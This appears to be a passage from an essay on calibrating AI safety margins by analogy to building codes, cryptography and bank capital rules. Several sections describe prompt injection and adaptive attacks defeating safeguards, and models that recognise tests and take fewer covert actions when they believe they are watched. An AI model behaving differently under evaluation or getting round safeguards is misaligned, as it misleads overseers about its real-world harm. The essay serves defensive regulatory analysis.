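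Another method assumes that the attack has already succeeded. The engineer removes a column from a computer model of the building and checks whether the remaining structure can carry the loads by another path. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, published guidelines for this "missing column" check in 2000. According to IRMI's *Quantifying the Risk for Progressive Collapse in New and Existing Buildings*, the GSA chose a stepwise elastic analysis because it takes less time and money than a rigorous analysis of specific threats. GSA's *Alternate Path Analysis and Design Guidelines for Progressive Collapse Resistance* (2013) specifies which load-bearing elements the engineer removes.

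Bruce Ellingwood, who later led the building-code calibration, worked on collapse with Edgar Leyendecker at the National Bureau of Standards in the 1970s. They compared the alternate-path method with specific local resistance, in which the engineer makes a critical element strong enough to survive a specified load. They gave load factors for both and concluded that the alternate-path method leaves the designer more flexibility. The alternate-path method also requires less knowledge of the attacker, because the calculation is the same whether a bomb, a lorry or a gas explosion destroyed the column.

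These rules have only a loose connection to a target reliability. The annual probability of collapse is

P(attack) × P(column lost, given an attack) × P(collapse, given the lost column)

Engineers can calculate the last term. *Reliability Analysis of Code-Conforming Steel-Frame Structures against Column-Loss Scenarios* does so for two steel frames that already met the code, so its reliability index, β, describes frames that were designed without using β. Facholli (2023) found that the individual elements of conventional reinforced concrete designs were not reliable enough in column-loss scenarios. Designs strengthened by the alternate-path method tended to be conservative when engineers used linear models.

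Suppose a committee accepts a one-in-a-million chance of collapse per year and believes that a building loses a column once in 10,000 years. It can then accept a 1 in 100 chance of collapse after a column is lost, which is a β of 2.3. But if someone has decided to destroy that column and can do it, the first two terms are both 1, and the building has a 1 in 100 chance of collapse when they attack. The 1 in 10,000 figure describes accidents reasonably well, but for attacks it is a guess about other people's intentions.

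Beck et al. (2022), in *Risk-based Design of Regular Frame Structures*, treat column removal as discretionary and use a probability threshold to decide when designing for it is worthwhile. The decision matters because, according to *Robustness Assessment of Reinforced Concrete Frames under Progressive Collapse Hazards*, the alternate-path method makes concrete frames significantly more robust but at considerable extra cost.

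An AI regulator could adapt the GSA's missing-column check by switching off one safeguard at a time, such as the filter that screens incoming requests, and requiring the others to keep harmful answers below a limit. The regulator would not need to know how an attacker might get past the filter. It would learn little from the test about an attack that defeats several safeguards at once, just as engineers learn little from the GSA's check about a bomb that destroys three columns.

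### Margins measured from the best known attack

Cryptographers have always had to assume an intelligent opponent. They state the strength of a cipher or signature scheme in bits, where n bits means the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations. The safety margin is the gap between that number and the most operations an attacker could carry out, and cryptographers do not attach a failure probability to it.

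The margin holds up well against faster computers and better use of known methods. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The record for factoring one of its public challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since February 2020 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number with the help of an AI coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with the company's model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*).

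Two records were set in 16 days, but the usual estimate of factoring work suggests that 896 bits takes only about seven times as much effort as 829, a difference of less than three bits of security. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimates 74 bits of security for the 862-bit number and 107 for a 2,048-bit key, today's recommended minimum. Breaking the longer key would take roughly ten billion times the effort. Old 1,024-bit keys have a much smaller safety margin, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents have since found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack them.

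A new idea can remove far more of the margin at once. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

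HAWK's designers could have restored the margin by doubling the key size. But the scheme's main attraction was its efficiency, so longer keys would have left little reason to use it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than the experts had. A committee may therefore find no published attack on a scheme because people have done little work looking for one.

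Ciphers that scramble data in repeated rounds have another kind of margin, which is the number of rounds beyond those that analysts can attack. Anthropic reported three such attacks:

| Cipher | Full number of rounds | Rounds attacked | Practical at that number of rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | No, it needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages |
| LEA | 24 | 13 | Yes, in under an hour on a desktop computer |
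| Serpent-128 | 32 | 6 | Yes |

The best previous attack on 13 rounds of LEA needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, and the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages. Anyone relying on the older figure for a 13-round version would have lost nearly all of the supposed margin. The full cipher has 11 more rounds. Extra rounds can give some protection even when an estimate of the attacker's work is badly wrong, although nobody can prove how much.

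In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses "have always existed" and were not an immediate threat. Neither the companies nor the US government has identified the affected standards (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). Some engineers quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) suspect elliptic-curve systems, but they are inferring this from the official advice. The systems were no stronger a year earlier, when analysts gave a higher estimate of their strength.

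Cryptographers respond to this by not relying on a single margin. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of specialists examined a separate result about the mathematics behind two new US standards. The attack would be impractical because it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions. The panel still advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all. AI developers could combine safeguards in the same way, but the same attack may well defeat two safeguards built on the same model.

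### Repeated and adaptive attacks on AI

Evaluators often report an attack's success rate for a single attempt. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also gave figures for repeated attempts. The test measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The last column shows what the single-attempt rate would imply for repeated attempts if each were independent and equally likely to work.

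| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded at least once | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The independent formula is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100. Some targets are probably easy and others hard, so once attackers have succeeded on the easy ones, further attempts achieve less. The experiments by Angell and colleagues show the same pattern, since most requests drew no harmful answer from Phi-4 even in 10,000 tries. A committee should measure the whole curve of success rate against number of attempts, because extrapolating from one attempt could make the margin far too wide, and using only the single-attempt rate would make it far too narrow.

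Those figures still come from attacks that evaluators specified in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had measured how well a defence resisted attacks designed without knowledge of it. A margin fitted to them would have failed even if every number in the calculation had been correct.

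Defences are improving. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. In cryptography, where each bit of security doubles the attacker's work, a roughly 40-fold increase adds a little over five bits. The institute had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

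Safety margins are better measured in attacker effort than in failure rates on random questions, because effort remains meaningful when someone is deliberately searching for failures. For example, a regulator could require safeguards to withstand 200 hours of work by a skilled team. It would have to recalculate that number whenever automated attacks became cheaper, and a team that failed for 200 hours might still succeed with more time.

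### Developers who choose what to submit

Developers do not need to cheat to use up a margin. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the hospital assistant, all with the same true rate of harmful answers, and submits the one with the best score. In the invented calibration, the quick check was typically wrong by a factor of about three, or 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The best of 20 independent draws lies 1.87 standard deviations from the mean, so the chosen version looks

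10^(0.5 × 1.87) ≈ 8.6

times safer than it is. The margin was 9. If 0.5 is the true spread, a version picked at random has about a 3% chance of exceeding what the margin covers, and the best-scoring version has about a 43% chance. Real versions of one assistant share many of their errors, so the effect would be smaller. It would still push in the unsafe direction every time.

A company can also train its assistant on questions like those in the check. That lowers the measured rate of harmful answers without making the assistant much safer in use, just as a developer could satisfy a perplexity limit without making a model less capable. The old relationship between the quick check and the rigorous analysis no longer holds, so the committee has to measure it again on systems whose developers knew the rule.

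Bank regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. Under the international Basel rules, a bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Regulators publish standard weights, but large banks may get permission to calculate their own with internal models. A bank that estimates its risk as lower can hold less capital, which raises returns for shareholders. In 2013 the Basel Committee reported that banks assessed the same hypothetical loans so differently that a capital ratio of 10% could be up to two percentage points higher or lower. Differences in judgement probably explain some of this variation, but banks also have an incentive to underestimate risk.

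The committee's answer, agreed in 2017, was an output floor. A bank's total from its internal models may not count for less than 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. Suppose the standard method gives $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a bank's model gives $50 billion, and the bank must hold 8% in capital:

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | $100 billion | $8 billion |
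| Internal model, no floor | $50 billion | $4 billion |
| Internal model with the floor | $72.5 billion | $5.8 billion |

The floor limits what a bank can gain from an optimistic model, without regulators having to prove that the model is wrong. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans are as safe as its model estimates, and gives the bank a reason to exchange them for riskier loans with the same standard weight.

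AI regulators would need a similar floor if developers could replace the quick check with their own full analysis. In the invented example, system D1 had a quick estimate of 8 harmful answers in 10,000. Multiplying by the margin of 9 gives 72, which is above the limit of 50, but the full analysis found only 5. With the banks' floor of 72.5%, the developer could lower the 72 only to 52, and a safe assistant would fail. With a floor of one-third, the developer could lower it to 24, and the assistant would pass. The banks' percentage is therefore far too high for a check that is often wrong by a factor of three. A floor may not be needed where an independent team does the full analysis.

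### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 US regulators discovered that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

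Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found evidence that a model sometimes behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

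To see how large the error could be, suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 100 of 10,000 cases when it classifies a conversation as real, and in 1 of 10,000 when it classifies it as a test. It correctly classifies 90% of tests and misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests.

- In testing, the rate is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1, or about 11 in 10,000.
- In use, the rate is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1, or about 95 in 10,000.

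The test understates the harm by a factor of almost nine, and asking more questions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Calibration can make matters worse. If the model recognises both the quick check and the rigorous analysis, the two will agree closely, so the committee will calculate a small spread and set a narrow margin. Leaving out a family of systems would not reveal the error, because the rigorous analysis used to judge the result has the same fault.

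### Making the conditions harder to choose

Operators can limit the number of tries. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and monitoring catches each failed attempt with probability d, after which the operator closes the account. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being caught is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d), or roughly p/d when p is much smaller than d

With p at 1 in 100,000 and d at only 1%, an attacker's chance of succeeding with one account is about 1 in 1,000. An attacker who can open 1,000 new accounts still has a 63% chance of succeeding, so the operator has to make accounts hard to replace. These measures don't protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can run a private copy as often as they like.

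Worst-case proofs solve the problem completely within the set of conditions they cover. Randomised smoothing, for example, guarantees that a model's answer stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the input, whether chance or an attacker produced it. A program proved to block doses above the label's maximum works equally well against a tired doctor and a saboteur. An attacker's obvious response is to find conditions the proof doesn't cover. The essay on high-reliability engineering similarly objects to long lists of prohibited actions because a capable AI would follow them to the letter while finding loopholes. Proofs are therefore most useful at a point that every harmful action must pass through, such as the interface that sends orders to a pharmacy.

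Secret tests make it harder for developers to train on the answers, but each score a developer receives reveals some information about the test. A standards body could allow one official submission per system, require developers to disclose how many versions they tried, and replace some of the questions each time. Secrecy does less to stop models from detecting tests, since a model can recognise an unfamiliar test by its style. Regulators responded to the Volkswagen scandal by measuring emissions on real roads. For the hospital assistants, the body could similarly take a random sample of real conversations, remove the patients' details and have clinicians grade the answers.

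Using independent testers removes the incentive to stop looking too early. The testers need enough access to adapt their attacks to a system. They should also report failed attempts. CIRG asks AI developers to do this for cryptography by publishing what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Checking the results takes people and time. Anthropic says Claude found the attack on seven rounds of AES in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. An attack that runs from start to finish, such as the one on HAWK, is much easier to verify, so a regulator should ask for working demonstrations under secure conditions wherever possible. Testers should also record which tools they used, because people reviewed HAWK for two years without finding a weakness that a model found in 60 hours.

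## When conditions change: revising a margin before it expires

Even when nobody attacks a system or games its tests, a margin can become too small because conditions no longer match the data used to set it. For a long time, structural engineers could mostly ignore this problem. According to NIST, the load factors of 1982 needed only minor changes over the next two decades. But the climate is now changing, so code committees have to calibrate against loads that will be different in 50 years.

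### Wind, snow and floods in a warming climate

*Effects of Nonstationarity of Extreme Wind Speeds and Ground Snow Loads* (2022) notes that structural codes treat the climate as stationary, meaning that the chance of a given storm stays the same from year to year. American committees have begun to drop this assumption for floods but not for wind. *Do the ASCE 7 wind speed maps include the effects of climate change*, from the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), explains that the wind maps still use only historical data, although most structures last 50 to 100 years and climate scientists expect stronger hurricanes. A chapter on future conditions, optional for designers and owners, is being prepared for the 2028 edition of ASCE 7.

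The snow loads in the 2022 edition draw on more than 40 years of additional records, which also describe the past. They show why the old snow factor of 1.6 gave uneven protection. According to Structure magazine, the ratio between very rare and moderately rare snow loads depends on the local climate, so no single multiplier suits every site.

Flood design changed more. Designers used to plan for the 100-year flood, which has about a 40% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years. In some coastal areas they also doubled the force of the water. *Major Changes to ASCE 7-22 Flood Loads* (Coulbourne, Cox and Mandrick, 2024) points out that this did not raise the height of the flood they designed for. Under a supplement from May 2023, designers of ordinary buildings use the 500-year flood, which has about a 10% chance in 50 years, and a load factor of 1.0. On the coast they must also add 50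 years of sea-level rise, using at least a straight-line extension of the historical trend. ENR, a construction magazine, describes the use of historical rates as a compromise, because the sea may rise faster than it has in the past.

Canada has gone further with its 2025 building code, the first national code to include climate projections (Jafarpur and Smith, 2026, *New 2025 National Building Code uses future climate data for first time*). The projections correspond to 2.5°C of global warming above the 1986–2016 average. The committee used the projected value where warming would make a requirement stricter, but kept the historical value where warming would relax it, because new buildings also have to cope with today's winters.

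The Canadian committee also reduced the load factors on wind and snow to 1.0, as Canadian Contractor's *Sunday Big Read* (2026) reports. Designers now use a wind load with a 1 in 500 chance of being exceeded each year and a snow load with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Most of the safety now comes from the climate data, so a new climate map can change designs without any change to the load factors.

Small changes in load can substantially change the probability of failure. The National Research Council of Canada considers future changes in wind load relatively small and uncertain across the country, but its simulations show an increase of more than 13% in Toronto. With the 1980 scatter figures for steel and wind, a 13% higher mean load would lower β from 2.5 to about 2.2 and raise the 50-year failure probability from about 1 in 160 to 1 in 70.

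*Climate Change Provisions for CSA S6:25 Canadian Highway Bridge Design Code* (Kennedy, Hong and colleagues, 2022) observes that a bridge design can be safe enough in its first decades and then become less safe every year. It recommends multiplying the design wind pressure by 1.05 to account in advance for decades of expected change. In the paper's simulations, this was enough to achieve a β of 3.5 over 75 years.

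### Better data, and a failure nobody had included

A committee may also need to recalibrate because its old data were poor. The live-load statistics behind the American highway bridge code came from a 1975 Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017) repeated the calibration with records of 34 million vehicles from 18 US states.

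| Factor | 2014 code | Recommended in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Road surface | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Live load | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Resistance in bending, steel and prestressed concrete | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Resistance in bending, reinforced concrete | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Data on over 3,000 times as many vehicles changed the estimate of safety very little. Bridges that followed the existing code still had a β of about 3.5, although the code's design load turned out to be too low for short spans. The factors changed mainly because Nowak and Iatsko used a different method. The original team had set each factored load two standard deviations above its mean. Nowak and Iatsko instead used the most likely combination of loads and strength at which a bridge would fail, where the loads are less extreme.

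Since the load and resistance factors both fell, the required strength barely changed. A steel girder with equal dead and live loads needs a strength of 3.00 times the dead load under the old rule and 3.11 times under the new one. Anyone who revises an AI margin should report how much of the change comes from new data and how much from a new method.

New data cannot correct for a failure that the analysts left out. On 7 November 1940, the four-month-old Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds. That push grows with the square of the wind speed, so a bridge that can withstand 100 miles per hour uses less than a fifth of its strength at 42. But the design calculations didn't include the twisting of the deck. The wind fed energy into that motion, so more strength against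 a steady push would not have saved the bridge.

The designers had also removed a protection without knowing it. Older suspension bridges generally had deep, stiff decks, and the extra stiffness helped prevent oscillation. Improved theory showed that a much shallower deck could carry the traffic and the steady wind, so the Tacoma engineers used girders only 8 feet deep on a span of 2,800 feet. An AI committee takes the same risk when it reduces a margin because of a better analysis, since part of the old margin may have covered failures that the analysis omits.

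### Four ways an AI system can outgrow its calibration

The margin for the invented hospital assistants depends on a cheap measure, the spread of its errors and a target. The table shows which of these each kind of change affects first:

| Change | Example | Part it invalidates first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | The assistant moves to a new model family | Error spread | Add the family to the reference set and refit |
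| Improvement after release | The assistant gets more time to reason | Cheap measure | Repeat the check with the improvement switched on |
| New use or tool | The assistant can send orders to the pharmacy | Target, and often the error spread | Set a new target and analyse the new use |
| Update to the model | The developer retrains it on user feedback | Cheap measure | Repeat the check |

Improvements after release are easy to overlook because they may need no large training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review, lists estimates that a single technique applied after the main training usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. One such technique could use up most or all of a sixfold buffer in a day, and it would not count toward a limit on training compute.

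New tools can change the limit on harmful answers even if the answers stay the same. Suppose doctors catch nine in ten harmful answers before they reach a patient. If the assistant starts sending orders directly to the pharmacy, the same rate of harmful answers would cause ten times as much harm. The limit would have to fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000 to keep patients as safe as before.

An ordinary update costs only $200 to check, unless the developer trained it on similar questions, in which case the committee also has to measure the error spread again.

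### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a quantity is M times below its limit and grows by a factor of g every year. After t years it has grown by gᵗ, so it reaches the limit when gᵗ = M. The margin therefore lasts

t = ln M / ln g

years. A sixfold margin lasts 1.6 years at threefold annual growth and 0.8 years at tenfold growth. Doubling the margin to twelve would add only about 0.6 or 0.3 years.

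For a limit on compute, g is the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is at the low end, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) fall between them.

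| Source of the estimate | Growth per year | Life of a sixfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10²³ operations | 2.2 | 27 months |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | About 3 to 4 | 16 to 21 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 9 months |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20 | 7 months |

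The estimates differ partly because developers often keep their training compute secret. The gains may also depend on a model's size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that a decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed to train small models by only a factor of 20, compared with more than 3,000 for large ones.

The AI Act's duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations took effect in August 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then by December 2026, 16 months later, a developer could match what 10²⁵ operations achieved in August 2025 with about 2.3 × 10²⁴, and stay below the limit. If it falls tenfold a year, about 4.6 × 10²³ would be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the largest models have used about five times more compute each year, so the limit becomes less useful for singling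 out the leading developers.

A regulator could lower the limit every year to match algorithmic progress, but nobody knows by how much. Over two years, Epoch AI's interval for the rate of progress implies dividing the limit by anything from 4 to 2,500. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would fall to somewhere between 4 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²⁴. Retesting capabilities directly is a better basis for revising the limit than indexing it to algorithmic progress.

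Capabilities also grow quickly. According to METR measurements cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the length of software and research tasks that a leading model completes half the time has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a sixfold margin in task length would last 10 to 18 months.

Even these lifetimes are too long, because they leave no room for errors in the test. If a factor of three in a sixfold margin covers test error, only a factor of two remains for growth. That factor of two lasts about eight months if growth is threefold a year, and less than four months if it is tenfold.

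The formula also assumes steady growth. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research feeds back into itself strongly enough to keep accelerating. If progress sped up from threefold in the first year to ninefold in the second, a sixfold margin would last 1.3 years instead of 1.6.

AI margins need expiry dates because AI progresses too fast for the Canadian bridge engineers' approach of allowing for future growth in advance. To cover five years of growth, a margin would have to be 243-fold if progress is threefold a year and 100,000-fold if it is tenfold.

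### Expiry dates, triggers and reports

The earlier capability rule implies an expiry date. The model scored 60 against a limit of 70, and its developer reserved 8.2 points for test error, which leaves 1.8 points for growth. If the score grows by a point a month, the approval should expire in just under eight weeks unless the developer retests the model. If the growth rate is uncertain, the committee should use a high estimate, since retesting early is much less harmful than relying on an expired margin.

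Some events should trigger a new calibration before that date:

- The developer adds a tool or opens the system to a new kind of use.
- A model family appears that the reference set doesn't contain.
- Someone finds a much cheaper attack or a technique that greatly improves existing models.
- Random audits find too many systems whose errors exceed the margin.
- Reports from users show more harm than the calibration predicted.

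The committee should choose the numbers for these triggers in advance. If a 95% margin is sound, each random audit has a 5% chance of finding a system that exceeds it. Two or more such systems in six audits would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so finding them is a good reason to refit.

Reports of serious harm arrive too slowly to be the only warning. Suppose that, on average, one overdose a month reaches a patient, while the program that checks doses blocks 30. If the assistant's error rate doubles, the hospital will see about two overdoses a month, but even at the old error rate, 26% of months would have two or more by chance. A rise from 30 blocked doses to 60 would be unmistakable within a month. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, but a calibration body would also need reports of near misses, such as blocked doses, and the number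 of uses to calculate rates.

### Who has the data

Building codes have an established system for revising safety margins. ASCE uses balanced committees of volunteers, gives the public at least 45 days to comment, and updates or reaffirms every standard at least every five years. ASCE 7 gets a new edition every six years, with supplements in between, according to Construction Defect Journal (2023). Much of the evidence is open to inspection, as it was in the 1980 study.

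AI has no equivalent committee, but some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

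The first results show how much such limits matter. METR assessed how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which bears directly on g. According to Globaia's summary of the 5 November report, METR found no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

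Outsiders cannot recalculate a margin from Anthropic's judgement, though its reason may be sound. But calibrating a margin does not require the full evidence. In the hospital example, anyone can refit the margin from ten ratios between the rigorous and simple estimates if they also know each system's family. Evaluators could publish such ratios without revealing how a model works. They would also need permission to pool results from different companies, and some public body would have to decide what margin the results support.

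### Committees that take years

The most obvious objection is that building codes change too slowly. The flood supplement came out in May 2023 but entered the American model building codes only in their 2027 editions (Goupil, 2026, *September 2026 message from Managing Director Jennifer Goupil*). Local governments then have to adopt those codes. Canada's 2025 code came out in December 2025, and Yukon will adopt it in June 2027 (Government of Yukon, *Get Yukon-related updates to the National Building Code*). At the rates above, four years of algorithmic progress amounts to a factor of 81 or 10,000, so an AI margin that went through this process would expire before it took effect.

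A committee could avoid most of the delay by voting on the target, the tests and the fitting formula, then letting software recalculate and publish the margin the same day a rigorous analysis is finished. With one average per model family, the invented calibration gave a 95% margin of about 30. If a fifth family is added and the simple check understates its harm by a factor of eight, the margin rises to 43. If the check is only a quarter too low for that family, the margin falls to 15.

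The slow part is then the rigorous analysis, which needs clinicians to grade answers. AI graders would be faster, but they may miss the same errors as the AI judge in the simple check. The reference set also stays small because models are replaced often, and results from retired systems are weak evidence about new ones. Refitting cannot account for a type of failure that the tests do not cover, such as the twisting of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

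The software should therefore be able to widen a margin immediately, but a reduction should wait until people have reviewed the evidence. The Canadian committee was similarly cautious, accepting climate projections only where they made requirements stricter. Developers would sometimes face margins wider than necessary, so reviewers should consider reductions on a fixed schedule, every few months.
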